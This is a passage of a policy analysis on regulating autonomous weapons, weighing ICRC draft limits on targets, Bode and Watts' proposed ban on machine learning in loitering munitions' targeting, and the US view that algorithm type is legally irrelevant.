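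A drone trained to recognise raised hands might spare some soldiers whom an artillery shell would kill, and a rule against weapons that target people would give up this benefit. But a gunner aims a shell at a place where someone has judged that there are enemy soldiers, while the drone would search for people over a wider area and a longer time. It would also have to recognise every other way a wounded or frightened person might qualify for protection.

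The restriction to military objectives by nature would still allow searches for radars, launchers and tanks, but not for lorries, bridges or occupied hotels. It would not apply to a missile that only holds on to a target its gunner has chosen, because such a missile falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone that finds a chosen lorry again after jamming would probably fall outside that definition too, if the interruption is short enough that the target is still the same lorry.

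Armed forces would lose something of military value, because an enemy army depends on ordinary lorries for fuel and ammunition. They could still attack those lorries with weapons whose operators select each target. The loss would be greatest where jamming is too heavy for an operator to see a lorry long enough to select it.

Neither addition limits the error rate. A seeker that looked only for tanks but mistook one bus in ten for a tank would comply with both. To limit such errors, the ICRC relies on other parts of the draft, including a ban on using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wanted to keep the requirements for testing in realistic and varied environments and for predictable, explainable functioning. If states dropped those parts and kept only the limits on targets, a weapon could comply and still often hit the wrong things.

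The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC cites an October 2026 UN committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on one. That is strong support for negotiations, but a state can want a treaty without supporting these particular limits.

### Prohibiting machine learning in targeting

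Bode and Watts go further for loitering munitions and want states to prohibit machine learning and other unpredictable AI algorithms in these weapons' targeting functions. Such algorithms could make it harder to predict and explain attacks and to hold anyone accountable for them. They would also keep autonomously operating loitering munitions out of populated areas.

Their proposal addresses the main weakness of trained models, the unreadable profile, and doesn't depend on test results that manufacturers may exaggerate or keep secret. But it covers only loitering munitions, the subject of their study. A glide bomb such as the Spice 250 could carry a model that the rule would forbid in a loitering munition, although people on the ground would face the same risk from either.

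A ban on trained models in targeting could also exclude the seeker that is better at telling targets from other objects. If a trained model mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher and an older shape-matching seeker mistook one in 100, the ban would permit only the older seeker. Depending on what counts as a targeting function, it might also forbid a trained model that only follows a tank chosen by a gunner, or one that can only call off an attack. A narrower rule could forbid the use of trained models to choose targets but still allow them to be used for tracking or rejecting targets.

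The United States rejects any rule based on technique. Repeating a comparison it first made in 2017, it said that the type of algorithm matters no more to the law than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. In its view, the law should be concerned with how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. The comparison correctly implies that using a neural network doesn't change a commander's duties. But it fails because the choice of algorithm affects what the commander can know before launch, whereas the fuel doesn't affect which object a rocket will strike.

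Bode and Watts could answer that the more discriminating seeker is hypothetical, since nobody has published evidence that one exists for searches in enemy territory. They could add that a performance standard is only as reliable as its tests, which outsiders rarely see. Their own rule would also be hard to check, because an inspector would need access to the software to find out whether it contained a trained model and what that model did.

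The ICRC's position paper takes a middle course based on how well users understand a weapon's effects. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, which it thinks would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A model frozen before deployment avoids that problem because it always gives the same result for the same image, but users may still be unable to predict how it will respond to images nobody has tried. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whatever technique the weapons use.

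The word "explain" is the hardest to satisfy with a frozen model. Engineers can measure how often it accepts a lorry, but they often can't say why it accepted a particular one. A defender could point out that armed forces have always relied on probabilities, such as the radius within which half of a bomber's bombs will fall. That radius surrounds a point the crew has chosen, so people can look at what lies inside it. A searching weapon's error rate shows how many mistakes to expect on average, but not which vehicles are in danger. Users can partly compensate by choosing a small area with little traffic, but they can do much less over a busy road network.
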